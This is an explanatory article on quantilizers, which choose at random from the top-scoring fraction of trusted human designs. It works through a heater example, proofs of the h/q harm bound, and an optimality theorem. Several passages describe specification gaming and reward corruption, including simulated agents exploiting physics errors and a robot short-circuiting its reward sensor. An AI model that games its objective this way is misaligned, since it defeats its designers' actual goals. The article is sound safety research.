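# Quantilizer bounds on harm relative to a base distribution of human designs

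## Incomplete design objectives and the idea of staying close to human designs

A quantilizer is a rule for choosing among options when the written objective leaves something out. It picks at random from the best-scoring few percent of a collection that people already trust, such as engineers' designs for a given product, whereas a maximizer takes the option with the highest score. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed the rule in 2015 for AI systems in general. It has a mathematical guarantee that, on average, the harm that the score misses is at most a fixed multiple of the harm that the trusted collection already does. Physical design is a natural place to try the idea because people have designed heaters and ladders for generations, and most of the results hurt nobody.

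In automated design, a program proposes a shape, a simulation tests it, a formula turns the results into a score, and the program keeps whatever improves the score. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) describes using GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to redesign a magnesium stent, a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed vessel open. Before use, a crimping tool squeezes the stent onto a balloon, which then inflates inside the vessel and bends the stent open. The score was a high percentile of the strain in the stent's bends, and the opened stent had to stay as wide as the original and use no more metal. GPT-6 Astra worked with about 1,650 values in the computer model of the stent and lowered the strain score by 32% on a budget of fifteen simulations.

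The researchers had left crimping out of the simulation to save computing time. They also tested one of GPT-6 Astra's earlier designs in a slower, more complete simulation, and much of the improvement remained. At full expansion, damage at the most damaged spot was 63% lower than in the original stent. However, the design needed about 16% more crimping force, and facing tips of the stent touched at full crimp. The trade-off may be a good one, but nobody chose it, because neither the score nor the limits covered crimping.

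### How a search finds what the score omits

Suppose a company wants a portable electric heater and scores candidate designs on heat per unit of cost, ignoring fire risk. A thermal cut-out stops the current when the heater gets too hot, and a steel grille keeps curtains off the element. Both add cost but no heat, so removing them raises the score.

Omitting fire safety from the formula can make high-scoring heaters systematically less safe, rather than safer in some cases and less safe in others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why. In its model, the world has $L$ attributes that a person values, and the score depends on only $J < L$ of them. A physical constraint makes the attributes compete, so that more of one leaves less room for the rest, and each attribute $k$ has a floor $b_k$ below which it cannot fall. The paper's first theorem is that if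 the search settles on a final state $s^*$, then $s^*_k = b_k$ for every attribute that the score omits. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, lowering it slightly would leave room under the constraint to increase an attribute that the score counts. This would raise the score, so the search could not have settled there.

An omitted attribute can reach its floor without disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. Their second theorem gives the condition under which disaster follows. For every level of total value, the feasible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, which means roughly that no attribute can go to infinity while the person stays as well off as before. Pushing any incomplete score to its limit then brings total value below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Their example is a content recommendation system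 whose score counts advertising revenue and quality of engagement but omits diversity and community well-being. As the system optimizes this score, total value rises at first, levels off, and then drops, so a little optimization helps and the damage comes from continuing.

All of this depends on competition for a shared resource. The heater fits the model in the case of the cut-out, which takes money that could be spent on heat. But a better fan might warm the room faster and also keep the casing cooler, and the omission would do no harm in that respect.

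The company should add fire risk to the score if it can measure it. But it would also have to add fumes from the hot plastic, the risk of a child sitting on the heater, and other harms, and the list has no obvious end. Even a complete list would not be enough, because the score could still weigh the harms wrongly. Adding fire risk would change very little if the score priced a house fire at two dollars. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and finds conditions under which a score that counts every attribute can lead to catastrophe because it trades them off at the wrong rates. In one of its illustrations, the state with the highest score is the worst feasible state for the people concerned.

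Testing on ordinary designs may not reveal this problem. Among heaters that competent people design, a high score might even go together with safety, since a good engineer tends to get both right. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call the failure of such a pattern "extremal Goodhart", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The score tracks the real goal over the usual range of designs but not beyond it. A weak search stays within that range, so the problem appears only when a stronger search leaves it, possibly all at once.

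Many cases of incomplete objectives have been documented. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions simulated creatures that were scored on walking speed and evolved large legs and fell over, and simulated swimmers that drew free energy from errors in the physics software. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers who built them, many of them about systems that met the letter of an objective and missed its purpose. This curated collection cannot be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs, because it leaves out uneventful runs, but it does show that the behaviour persists in large modern models.

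*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which is about software written by AI agents, stresses that exploiting an omission requires neither deception nor any intent to evade checks, and that agents go through versions orders of magnitude faster than people do. Trying more designs by itself makes finding an exploit more likely. A team that tries forty heaters may never find the one that games the formula, but a program that tries forty million probably will.

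### The heater in numbers

Suppose the company gave its brief to many competent engineers and collected their designs. Some designs would come up often and others hardly ever. A probability distribution over designs gives each design a chance of zero or more, and the chances add up to 1. The list of designs is finite because designs here are computer files of limited size. The base distribution, written $P$, is the trusted distribution that a selection rule starts from. For the heater, $P(x)$ is the chance that a human engineer with this brief produces design $x$.

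The support of $P$ is the set of designs with $P(x) > 0$. It includes a heater without a cut-out, because some engineer will design one, but not a heater with a live wire for a handle. Human practice provides no evidence about how designs outside the support behave.

$U(x)$ is the score of a design $x$, here its heat per unit of cost, and $c(x) \ge 0$ is its hidden cost, the harm that $U$ leaves out. For simplicity, suppose that $c(x) = 1$ for a seriously hazardous heater and $c(x) = 0$ for any other, and that 1 in 10,000 human designs is seriously hazardous. Both the heater and this figure are invented.

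An expected value is an average in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. The base rate of harm, $h$, is the expected hidden cost of a design drawn from the base distribution:

$$h = \sum_x P(x)\,c(x) = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\times 1 + \frac{9{,}999}{10{,}000}\times 0 = 0.0001$$

No actual heater has a hidden cost of 0.0001. The number belongs to the draw, before anyone knows which design will come out.

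The company can copy its engineers by drawing one design at random from $P$, which gives an expected hidden cost of 0.0001 but only an ordinary score. Or it can choose the highest-scoring design in the support of $P$. Hazardous designs are rare, but they save money on the cut-out, which raises their scores, so the top design may well be hazardous. If it is, the hidden cost of this policy is 1, ten thousand times the expected hidden cost of a random draw.

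A quantilizer is a compromise between copying and maximizing, and a fraction $q$ determines how close it is to each. The heater example uses $q = 1/100$ throughout, so the quantilizer keeps the best-scoring hundredth of the base distribution $P$ and draws a design from it at random, in proportion to $P$. $Q(x)$ is the probability that it returns design $x$. Its expected hidden cost is at most $1/q$ times the base rate, which for the heater is 1 in 100.

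### What human designs know

The argument for staying close to $P$ is that engineers fit cut-outs for reasons they never put in a formula, such as a recall they remember or a colleague who would object. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* lists the engineering common sense of decades of practice among the things that written requirements miss. The score omits that knowledge, and much of it was never written down, but it shaped the designs. A search that favours human designs, and pushes only moderately toward the high scorers among them, inherits some of it.

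*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) makes a similar argument about robots. A robot enters a room where a person has been living and sees an unbroken vase. Moving about carelessly would probably have smashed it, so the robot can infer that the person took care and that vases matter to her. Cut-outs in nearly every heater are similar evidence. The robot can't make the same inference about the room's carpet, which would look the same whether or not the person cared about it. Likewise, human-designed heaters carry information about the dangers engineers responded to, but little about dangers no engineer had noticed.

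Carey formalizes the intuition by treating real performance as the sum of an explicit reward $U$, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward $I$, which the designer did not. Human demonstrations are "$k$-adequate" if the expected value of $I$ over them is at least $-k$. In other words, a teacher may leave things out of the instructions but must then show them in practice. If the hidden cost is $c = -I$, the condition becomes $h \le k$.

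This requirement is weaker than it may look because it applies to the collection as a whole, not to each member. Demski and Garrabrant compare the collection to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has confirmed that any particular apple is.

Staying close to human designs makes it harder to find excellent designs that people would rarely produce. Dharna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was so unconventional that players thought the operator had made a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. A program that drew its moves from ordinary human play would rarely, if ever, have found it. The heater company accepts the same kind of loss in exchange for a limit on hazards that it cannot list.

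### Where the idea comes from

Taylor was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. The forum index *Quantilization* dates her first post on the rule to 28 September 2015. The full paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, came out that November, and AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* page lists it as a workshop paper from the association's 2016 conference on artificial intelligence.

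MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, gives the example of a system whose task is to win money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. The options in that example are actions rather than designs, and the base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. Handing over a design is also an action, so the mathematics applies unchanged to a design program, but it is less obvious that the same trust in the base distribution is justified.

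The wider problem of building a system that optimizes only as much as needed is called mild optimization. In a survey of open research areas, Taylor et al. (2016) observe that many AI systems were mild only because they lacked resources and ability, so they become less mild as they improve. An older remedy is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that is good enough, but it does not specify which of those options the system takes. If a clever system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% confidence, the first plan it finds might be to make as many as physically possible, which meets the target. A heater program with a minimum score could likewise stop at the first design that reaches it, whether or not that design has a cut-out. Quantilization specifies how to choose among the options it keeps, selecting each with probability proportional to its probability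 under the base distribution.

Whether a heater company should rely on any of this depends on a mathematical question and an empirical one. The mathematical question is whether the ceiling on expected hidden cost follows from a low base rate of harm in the base distribution, and whether some other rule could do better. The empirical question is whether a company can get such a distribution. Real companies have files of past designs, not an endless supply of engineers, so they would probably draw from a generative model, a program that learns from examples to produce new ones like them. Someone has to check that the files are as safe as the argument needs and that the model's output resembles them closely enough. Taylor et al. recognized from the start that the main practical difficulty is finding a base that is safe to sample at random, yet good enough that a random pick from its top 1% will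 probably do the job.

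## How the choice is made and why expected harm is at most 1/q times the base rate

According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a quantilizer needs a trusted base distribution, a fraction and an ordering of the options. For the heater company, these are $P$, $q = 1/100$ and the ordering by the score $U$. The program can't measure the hidden cost $c$, so it doesn't use $c$ to choose.

### The procedure

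To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that engineers with the heater brief only ever produce six designs. The program chooses among them in four steps:

1. It sorts the designs by score, highest first.
2. It works down the list, adding up the base probabilities, until the running total reaches $q$. The score at that point is the threshold, $t$.
3. It keeps every design that scores above $t$. If the designs that score exactly $t$ would push the total past $q$, it keeps only part of their probability, cutting each by the same proportion, so that the total comes to exactly $q$.
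4. It draws one design at random from what it has kept, in proportion to the kept probability.

The table gives the result, with the score in watts per dollar of production cost.

| Design | Score $U$ | Base probability $P$ | Quantilizer's probability $Q$ | Ratio $Q/P$ | Hidden cost $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-out | 95 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Ceramic | 90 | 0.0039 | 0.39 | 100 | 0 |
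| Tall fan heater | 80 | 0.0080 | 0.40 | 50 | 0 |
| Flat fan heater | 80 | 0.0040 | 0.20 | 50 | 0 |
| Oil-filled | 60 | 0.4840 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wire coil | 50 | 0.5000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The running total is 0.0001 after the heater with no cut-out and 0.0040 after the ceramic heater. The two fan heaters tie on 80, and including both in full would raise the total to 0.0160, which is above 0.01, so 80 is the threshold. Reaching 0.01 takes only another 0.0060, which is half of the fan heaters' combined 0.0120, so the program keeps half of each one's probability. Dividing the kept probabilities by 0.01 makes them add up to 1 and gives the column for $Q$.

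In this example, a random human design scores about 55 on average, the quantilizer's pick about 84, and the maximizer's pick 95. The chance of a hazardous heater is 1 in 10,000 with a random human design, 1 in 100 with the quantilizer, and 100% with the maximizer.

The "top hundredth" means a hundredth of the probability, not a hundredth of the designs on the list. If the program weighted all six designs equally, the heater with no cut-out, which one engineer in 10,000 produces, would count as much as the wire coil, which half of them produce. The base rate of harm would then be 1 in 6.

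A quantilizer needs a rule for ties, and the choice of rule can matter. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shares the remaining probability among tied options in proportion to their base probability, as in the table. Carey puts tied options in an arbitrary order, so that only one of them loses part of its probability. If the tall fan heater comes first, its probability is 0.60 and the flat one's is 0. If the flat one comes first, it gets 0.40 and the tall one gets 0.20. The guarantee holds in every case, but if the flat fan heater had a defect that nobody knew about, the chance of selecting it would depend on the arbitrary order. Proportional sharing avoids this.

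### The proof

Write $P(U>t)$ for the total base probability of the designs that score above $t$, and $P(U=t)$ for the total of those that score exactly $t$. The threshold is the lowest score on the list for which $P(U>t) \le q$. The share of the tied probability that the program keeps is

$$r = \frac{q - P(U>t)}{P(U=t)},$$

which for the heaters is $(0.01 - 0.004)/0.012 = 1/2$. The quantilizer's probabilities are then

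$$Q(x) = \begin{cases} P(x)/q & \text{if } U(x) > t \\ r\,P(x)/q & \text{if } U(x) = t \\ 0 & \text{if } U(x) < t. \end{cases}$$

Every design $x$ satisfies $Q(x) \le P(x)/q$. The two sides are equal above the threshold, and $Q(x)$ is zero below it, so only the designs at the threshold need checking. For these, the bound requires $r \le 1$. If $r$ were greater than 1, the designs scoring $t$ or more would have a total probability below $q$, so some designs would have to score below $t$. The next score down would then also meet the condition for a threshold, which is impossible because $t$ is the lowest score that meets it.

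So the ratio cap of a quantilizer, the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any design, is $1/q$, or 100 for the heater. The cap also holds for any set of designs, because it holds for each design in the set and the probabilities add. For example, if 1 in 1,000 human-designed heaters has a plastic grille, at most 1 in 10 of the quantilizer's heaters does.

The bound on harm takes one more line:

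$$\sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \sum_x \frac{P(x)}{q}\,c(x) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x P(x)\,c(x) \;=\; \frac{h}{q}.$$

For the heater, the upper bound on expected harm is $h/q = 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01$. With $q = 1/10$, expected harm would be at most ten times the base rate instead of a hundred times, but the average score would also be lower. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that the rule is optimal among those that limit harm in this way.

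The inequality in that line depends on $c(x) \ge 0$, because it comes from multiplying both sides of $Q(x) \le P(x)/q$ by $c(x)$, and multiplying by a negative number would reverse it. A negative hidden cost is a benefit that the score misses. Suppose the wire coil heater is unusually quiet, which the score ignores, and give it a hidden cost of $-0.0002$. Half of all human designs are wire coils, so they contribute an average benefit of 0.0001 per design, which exactly cancels the expected harm from the missing cut-out. The base rate is now zero, and so is $h/q$. Yet the quantilizer still returns the hazardous heater one time in a hundred, which is a hundred times as often as the base distribution does, and it never returns the wire coil, so its expected harm exceeds the bound of zero.

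Carey repairs the bound for the case where hidden benefits have a known limit $b$. Adding $b$ to every hidden cost makes all of them non-negative, so the original argument applies. Subtracting $b$ again at the end gives

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \le \frac{h}{q} + \frac{1-q}{q}\,b.$$

In the quiet heater example, $b = 0.0002$ and the right-hand side is 0.0198, above the true figure of 0.01. But allowing for benefits loosens the bound considerably, because the limit on them is multiplied by 99.

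### Why the draw is random

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) explains why it helps for a program to choose at random from the top hundredth instead of taking the highest-ranked option. The agents in the paper receive a false reward in some situations. For example, a house robot gets the maximum reading when it stands in the shower and short-circuits its sensor. Random choice helps when the false readings are exactly the ones the agent goes for, as in the cases that worry people, but it would not help if they fell in random places.

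They compare drawing at random from the top fraction of designs to a precaution used with Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most inputs and slow on a few. Some programmers shuffle the input first so that no particular input is reliably slow. Similarly, with a random draw, a single design that games the score is no longer certain to be chosen.

Their main numerical example uses the same arithmetic as the heater example. At most 0.1% of the agent's possible states give a false reward, and at least 3.2% have an observed reward of 0.968 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that picks at random from those high-reward states lands in one with a false reward at most $0.001/0.032$ of the time, or about 3%. In the long run, it loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with the best possible agent. Under the same conditions, the agents that maximize reward can lose nearly everything.

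Everitt and colleagues also show that a common, partly random rule called ε-greedy, which usually takes the best-looking option and occasionally takes a random one, has no comparable guarantee. With the six heaters, an ε-greedy program that chose at random 10% of the time would return the heater with no cut-out the other 90% of the time. That is about 9,000 times its base probability, whereas the quantilizer's limit is 100 times.

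### When actual harm reaches the bound

The bound allows for the worst possible relation between score and harm. The exact figure depends on how much of the base distribution's hidden cost falls in the part that the quantilizer keeps. If that share is $s$, then the expected hidden cost is exactly

$$s \times \frac{h}{q}.$$

In the table, the only hazardous design has the highest score, so all of the hidden cost is in the kept part. Then $s = 1$, and the expected hidden cost is 0.01, which equals the bound. Because this case reaches the bound, no proof that uses only $h$ and $q$ can give a lower one.

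If the hazardous design were instead a badly made heater with a score of 40 and the same base probability, $h$ would still be 0.0001 and the bound would still be 0.01. But the quantilizer would never return that design, so the expected hidden cost would be zero. If hazard were unrelated to score, the top hundredth would contain the same proportion of hazardous heaters as the whole base, and the expected hidden cost would be 0.0001, the same as for a random human design.

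The company cannot tell which of these cases it is in without measuring the harm it left out. It has some reason to fear the worst case, because omitting the cut-out raises the score. A hazard like a badly fitted plug saves hardly any money and is probably much less closely tied to the score.

A score can help even when it is badly wrong about the output it ranks highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a generator with three possible outputs. Two ordinary outputs have a probability of 0.49 each, and a third has 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare and worst output gets the highest reward. The paper uses the example to show how strong optimization goes wrong and does not apply a quantilizer. A quantilizer with $q = 1/2$ would return the worst output 4% of the time and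 the best one 96% of the time, for an average acceptability of 0.88. Copying the generator gives 0.743, and maximizing the reward gives 0.4.

If an output's hidden cost is how far its acceptability falls short of 0.9, the base rate is 0.157 and the bound is 0.314. The quantilizer's actual expected cost is 0.02, well below both, because the reward ranks the two ordinary outputs correctly and so the quantilizer drops the mediocre one. With $q = 1/50$, however, it would return the worst output every time.

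Someone who knew more about the harm in the base distribution could replace $h/q$ with a tighter upper bound. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) describes conditional value at risk, a measure used in finance, as the expected cost in a given fraction of the worst cases. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (Ang, Sun and Yao, 2015) proves that this is also the highest expected cost any distribution can have if its probability ratio to a base distribution is capped. When the cap is $1/q$, the fraction is $q$. The heater company's expected hidden cost is therefore at most the average hidden cost of the worst hundredth of human designs.

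For the heater, this gives the same bound as $h/q$. The hazardous designs all fall in the worst hundredth and make up one part in a hundred of it, so its average harm is 0.01. But suppose instead that every human-designed heater does the same slight harm of 0.0001, perhaps by stirring up dust. The base rate is unchanged and $h/q$ is still 0.01, but the average harm in the worst hundredth is now 0.0001, as it would be for any selection from these heaters.

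The two ceilings also differ when harm is common. If 5% of human heaters were seriously hazardous, $h/q$ would be 5, which is useless as a limit on a cost that never exceeds 1. The average over the worst hundredth would be 1, which correctly allows for the possibility that every heater in the top hundredth is hazardous. In general, harm can reach $h/q$ only if harmful designs make up no more than a fraction $q$ of the base. Ang and colleagues' result also covers negative costs, so it applies to the quiet heater without modification. However, it requires knowing about the worst designs in particular, whereas $h/q$ requires only the average harm across the base. A company that knew about the worst designs could probably include that knowledge in the score.

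### What the guarantee covers

The bound limits average harm over draws, and the company will probably draw only once. In the worst case, each draw has a 1% chance of giving a hazardous heater, so a company that made 100 independent draws, for 100 different products, would have a 63% chance of getting at least one hazardous design. Whether a particular heater has a cut-out can't be worked out from the bound, but anyone who can open the casing can check.

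The average can also be low when the base includes a rare disaster. Suppose all the hidden cost in the base came from one design that one engineer in ten billion would produce, and that does a million times as much harm as an ordinary hazardous heater. The base rate would still be 0.0001. The quantilizer would return that design with probability at most 1 in 100 million, and the expected hidden cost would still be at most 0.01. Many people would not regard this as the same risk as a 1 in 100 chance of an ordinary hazard, but the bound is the same for both. A company that gives the disaster more weight than this average does would have to assign it a larger hidden cost.

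The average hidden cost does limit the chance of serious harm. Because hidden cost is never negative, the chance that it is $a$ or more is at most the average divided by $a$; otherwise those cases alone would contribute more than the whole average. If heaters could have any hidden cost from 0 to 1, the chance of drawing one with a cost of at least 0.5 would be at most $0.01/0.5$, or 1 in 50.

The guarantee is attractive because it requires no knowledge of what the harm is. The program chooses using only $P$ and $U$, and the proof works for every non-negative $c$, so the bound applies to every kind of harm in the same draw. If 1 in 5,000 human heaters gives off dangerous fumes, then at most 1 in 50 of the quantilizer's heaters do, even if no one at the company has thought about fumes. The bounds for different harms can also be added. If a hazardous fire risk and dangerous fumes each have a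 hidden cost of 1, their combined expected cost is at most $0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03$.

The factor of 100 holds whatever the base rate is, but to bound the risk, someone must know the base rate or an upper limit for it. If 1 in 50 human heaters gave off dangerous fumes, the bound on the probability would be 2, which rules nothing out. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* calls for a base from which one could draw many times without ever getting a bad output. The proof does not need a base that safe, but a quantilizer does need a safer base than imitation does. A company that would accept a hazard in 1 of every 10,000 draws needs a base with a hazard in no more than 1 of every million. The calculation also assumes draws from $P$ itself, so a generative model that only approximates $P$ would change the figures.

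The guarantee depends on how probable a design is under the base distribution, not on how closely it resembles a familiar design. A common oil-filled heater with one earth wire left out looks the same as the normal version, but if only one engineer in a billion would leave out that wire, the quantilizer returns this design at most once in ten million draws. A strange-looking heater shaped like a picture frame could be quite a likely choice if one engineer in a thousand would design it and it scored well.

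MIRI's discussion of delegation depends on the same point. A satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work. For a quantilizer, delegating the work is an option with a base probability, like any other. If people would delegate in one case in a million, a quantilizer with $q = 1/100$ does so in at most one in 10,000, however high that option scores. This protection depends on the base probability being low, so it would disappear in a design office where engineers routinely passed their briefs to an optimizing program.

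Designs that are individually rare can be much more probable as a group. Suppose a million slightly different heaters have no cut-out, and one engineer in ten billion would produce each of them. A quantilizer would be very unlikely to return any particular one. Together, though, they have a base probability of 1 in 10,000, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could return one of them as often as 1 time in 100. The safety bound therefore depends on the total base probability of the hazardous designs, however many there are.

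### Copying one design a million times

A manufacturer might draw one design and build a million heaters from it. In the worst case, the design has a 1 in 100 chance of being hazardous, so the expected number of hazardous heaters is 10,000. That number would be the same if the manufacturer drew a separate design for each heater, because expected values add up whether or not the outcomes depend on one another.

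The expected number of hazardous heaters is 10,000 in each case, but the likely outcomes differ. With a million independent draws, the number would almost always lie between 9,700 and 10,300. With a single design, there is a 99% chance of no hazardous heaters and a 1% chance of a million. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically falls from its average, is about 100 for the separate designs and about 99,500 for the single one. With 100 designs and 10,000 units of each, the standard deviation is just under 10,000, and there is a 37% chance of no hazardous heaters.

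Concentrated harm is easier to find than scattered harm. Testing a few units of a single design may expose a fault that all million heaters share, and one recall notice covers them. Finding 10,000 faults among a million unique heaters would mean inspecting every heater. The manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to test the design after the draw and before production, since a test takes little effort compared with the harm it could prevent.

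If the fault gets through, however, a million hazardous heaters could do more than a million times the harm of one, because the manufacturer might go bankrupt and be unable to fund a recall, and hospitals might have more burns patients than they could treat. An average per heater omits this extra harm. We can include it by defining $c(x)$ as the harm from a whole production run of design $x$, and the same proof still works. Suppose a run of a million hazardous heaters does as much harm as three million separate ones. The base rate per run is $0.0001 \times 3{,}000{,}000 = 300$, and the bound is 30,000 instead of 10,000. But the base rate must now also describe whole runs of human designs, and a figure from prototypes or small batches would be too low.

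## Why no other rule promises more, and when the promise fails

Other rules also stay close to human designs. The heater company could copy its engineers nine times in ten and take the highest-scoring design the tenth time, or it could subtract points from unusual designs and pick the one with the highest remaining score. Taylor proved that if the company knows only the average hidden cost of human designs, and hidden cost is never negative, no such rule can guarantee more than a quantilizer does.

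### The optimality theorem

Imagine an opponent who sees the company's rule and then decides which designs are harmful. The opponent has to keep every hidden cost at zero or more, and the average over human designs at $h$. Let $S(x)$ be the probability that the rule returns design $x$, and let $\rho$ be its ratio cap, the largest value of $S(x)/P(x)$. Then

$$\sum_x S(x)\,c(x) = \sum_x \frac{S(x)}{P(x)}\,P(x)\,c(x) \le \rho h.$$

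The opponent can always reach this limit by choosing the design $x^*$ whose probability the rule raises by the largest factor, giving it a hidden harm of $h/P(x^*)$, and making every other design harmless. The average over human designs is still $h$, and the expected hidden harm under the rule is $S(x^*)\,h/P(x^*) = \rho h$. The worst case therefore depends on the rule only through $\rho$. If the rule sometimes returns a design outside the support of $P$, there is no limit, because the opponent can make that design arbitrarily harmful without changing the average over human designs.

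The other half of the theorem is about the score. Among all rules with $S(x) \le P(x)/q$ for every design, the quantilizer $Q$ has the highest average score. To see this, take the quantilizer's threshold $t$ and consider

$$\sum_x \big(Q(x) - S(x)\big)\big(U(x) - t\big).$$

Above the threshold, $Q(x)$ equals its maximum, $P(x)/q$, so both brackets are zero or positive. Below it, $Q(x)$ is zero, so neither bracket is positive and their product is at least zero. At the threshold the product is zero. The sum is therefore at least zero. Because $Q$ and $S$ each add up to 1, the terms in $t$ cancel, which leaves $\sum Q(x)U(x) \ge \sum S(x)U(x)$.

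Together, the two halves mean that for any rule with a finite ratio cap, some quantilizer has at least as good a score and guarantee. For example, the company that copies its engineers nine times in ten and otherwise maximizes would choose the heater with no cut-out from the six in the earlier table about 10% of the time, or 1,001 times as often as its engineers would. Its worst-case hidden cost is 0.1, ten times that of the quantilizer with $q = 1/100$, and its average score is 59, compared with 84 for that quantilizer. A quantilizer with the same ratio cap of 1,001 would average 90.5.

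Ang and colleagues proved the half about scores for conditional value at risk, with large losses in place of high scores. Expected Shortfall is another name for the same measure, and *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall* (2023) gives a formula for it on a finite list of outcomes. The formula counts only part of the last outcome if the whole doesn't fit, just as a quantilizer keeps only part of a tie.

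Leaving out the cut-out raises a heater's score, so harm could end up where the opponent would put it, even though no real opponent is hiding faults in heaters. A company that knew only the very cheapest heaters were dangerous could do better than the theorem allows by skipping those and drawing from the next best.

### The score as an estimate

*Quantilization* lists a second post by Taylor, from January 2016, which presents the result as a way of avoiding Goodhart's law. Here the score $U$ estimates a design's true value $V$, and its average absolute error over human designs is at most $k$. This condition still allows large errors on rare designs. If one engineer in 10,000 would produce a particular heater, the score could overrate it by $10{,}000k$ without breaking the condition.

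Someone who wants the best guaranteed true value has to allow for such errors. In the worst case the score never underrates a design, because underrating would only make the result better than expected. The overestimate $U(x) - V(x)$ is then a hidden harm that is never negative and averages at most $k$, so the earlier argument applies and the best rule is a quantilizer for some $q$. Taylor also allows doing nothing, which is the right choice if no quantilizer can guarantee a better result.

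On this reading, the company only has to believe that its formula is about right, on average, for the heaters people actually design, rather than right about every possible heater.

### When the score also misses benefits

Carey considers the case where a design can be better than its score as well as worse. A design's true value is $U(x) - c(x)$, its score minus its hidden cost, so the two must be in the same units. A hidden benefit is a negative $c(x)$. The best rule depends on whether the hidden costs or the hidden benefits are limited.

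Suppose first that no design has a hidden benefit greater than $b$, while hidden harm has no limit. By the earlier bound for this case, the quantilizer guarantees an average true value of at least

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,U(x) - \frac{h}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,b,$$

and Carey proves that no other rule has a better guarantee than the best quantilizer. The last term looks wasteful, but an opponent can make the company pay all of it. They give every design except $x^*$ the full benefit $b$, which lets them put more harm on $x^*$ without changing the average. In the earlier example of the quiet wire coil, the opponent reaches the bound of 0.0198 exactly by making the heater with no cut-out twice as harmful and giving all the others a benefit of 0.0002.

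Many household products probably fit this case. A heater can burn a house down, but the benefits its score leaves out, such as being quiet or easy to repair, are modest.

A greeting card is closer to the opposite case, in which hidden harm can't exceed some limit $m$ but hidden benefits have no limit. Maximizing therefore guarantees $\max U - m$. Imitation guarantees the average human score minus $h$. A quantilizer has a worse guarantee than maximizing because it never returns most human designs. The opponent can give the full harm $m$ to every design the quantilizer might return and offset this in the average with a large benefit on one it never returns.

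With the heater scores, suppose the worst hidden fault is a rattle that subtracts 20 points. Maximizing guarantees $95 - 20 = 75$, the quantilizer $84 - 20 = 64$, and imitation about 55, so the company should maximize. If the worst fault subtracts 1,000 points and $h$ is still small, maximizing guarantees $-905$, the quantilizer $-916$, and imitation still about 55, so the company should imitate. Carey's theorem as printed states that no rule can beat either maximizing or imitation, but the proof shows only the slightly weaker result that no rule can beat the better of the two.

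If neither harm nor benefit has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. Any other rule must return some design more often than people do and another less often. The opponent can make the first very harmful and the second beneficial enough that the two cancel in the human average. Suppose a heater with no cut-out does 10,000 units of harm and makes up 0.0001 of human designs, while a wire coil does 2 units of good and makes up half of them. The human average is $0.0001 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0$. The quantilizer returns the heater with no cut-out 1% of the time and never returns the wire coil, so its expected hidden harm is 100. Multiplying the harm and the benefit by a million would leave the human average at zero but raise the quantilizer's expected harm to 100 million.

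This last case doesn't describe a heater well, but it may be a fair model of a new refrigerant, whose effects on the atmosphere could be much larger than anything included in its score. A quantilizer may still do well there. In Carey's simulations, quantilizers did well compared with maximizers even where they had no guarantee.

A company can often avoid these difficulties by counting harms and benefits separately. If $h$ includes only the harms of human designs, then $h/q$ limits the harm from the quantilizer's designs whatever their benefits are. Taylor defines hidden cost this way, as the amount by which an action is worse than doing nothing, or zero if the action is better. The harms in a company's recall and injury records are also easier to count than the benefits its heaters have provided.

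A quantilizer can still lose all the hidden benefits of human designs, as with the quiet wire coil, though the loss can never exceed the average hidden benefit of those designs. Taylor worried about a more serious case, in which ordinary human actions have enormous long-run effects, good and bad, that nearly cancel out. Harm counted by itself would then be large even in the base distribution, and a quantilizer might multiply it and lose the good that had been offsetting it.

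### Likelihood penalties and total variation limits

A simple way to discourage strange designs is to subtract a penalty for being unlikely and choose the design with the highest value of

$$U(x) - \lambda \log \frac{1}{P(x)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$ and natural logarithms, the heater with no cut-out still wins, by 85.8 to 84.5 for the ceramic heater. With $\lambda = 3$ the ceramic heater wins, by 73.4 to 67.4. Above about 6.2, the oil-filled heater wins.

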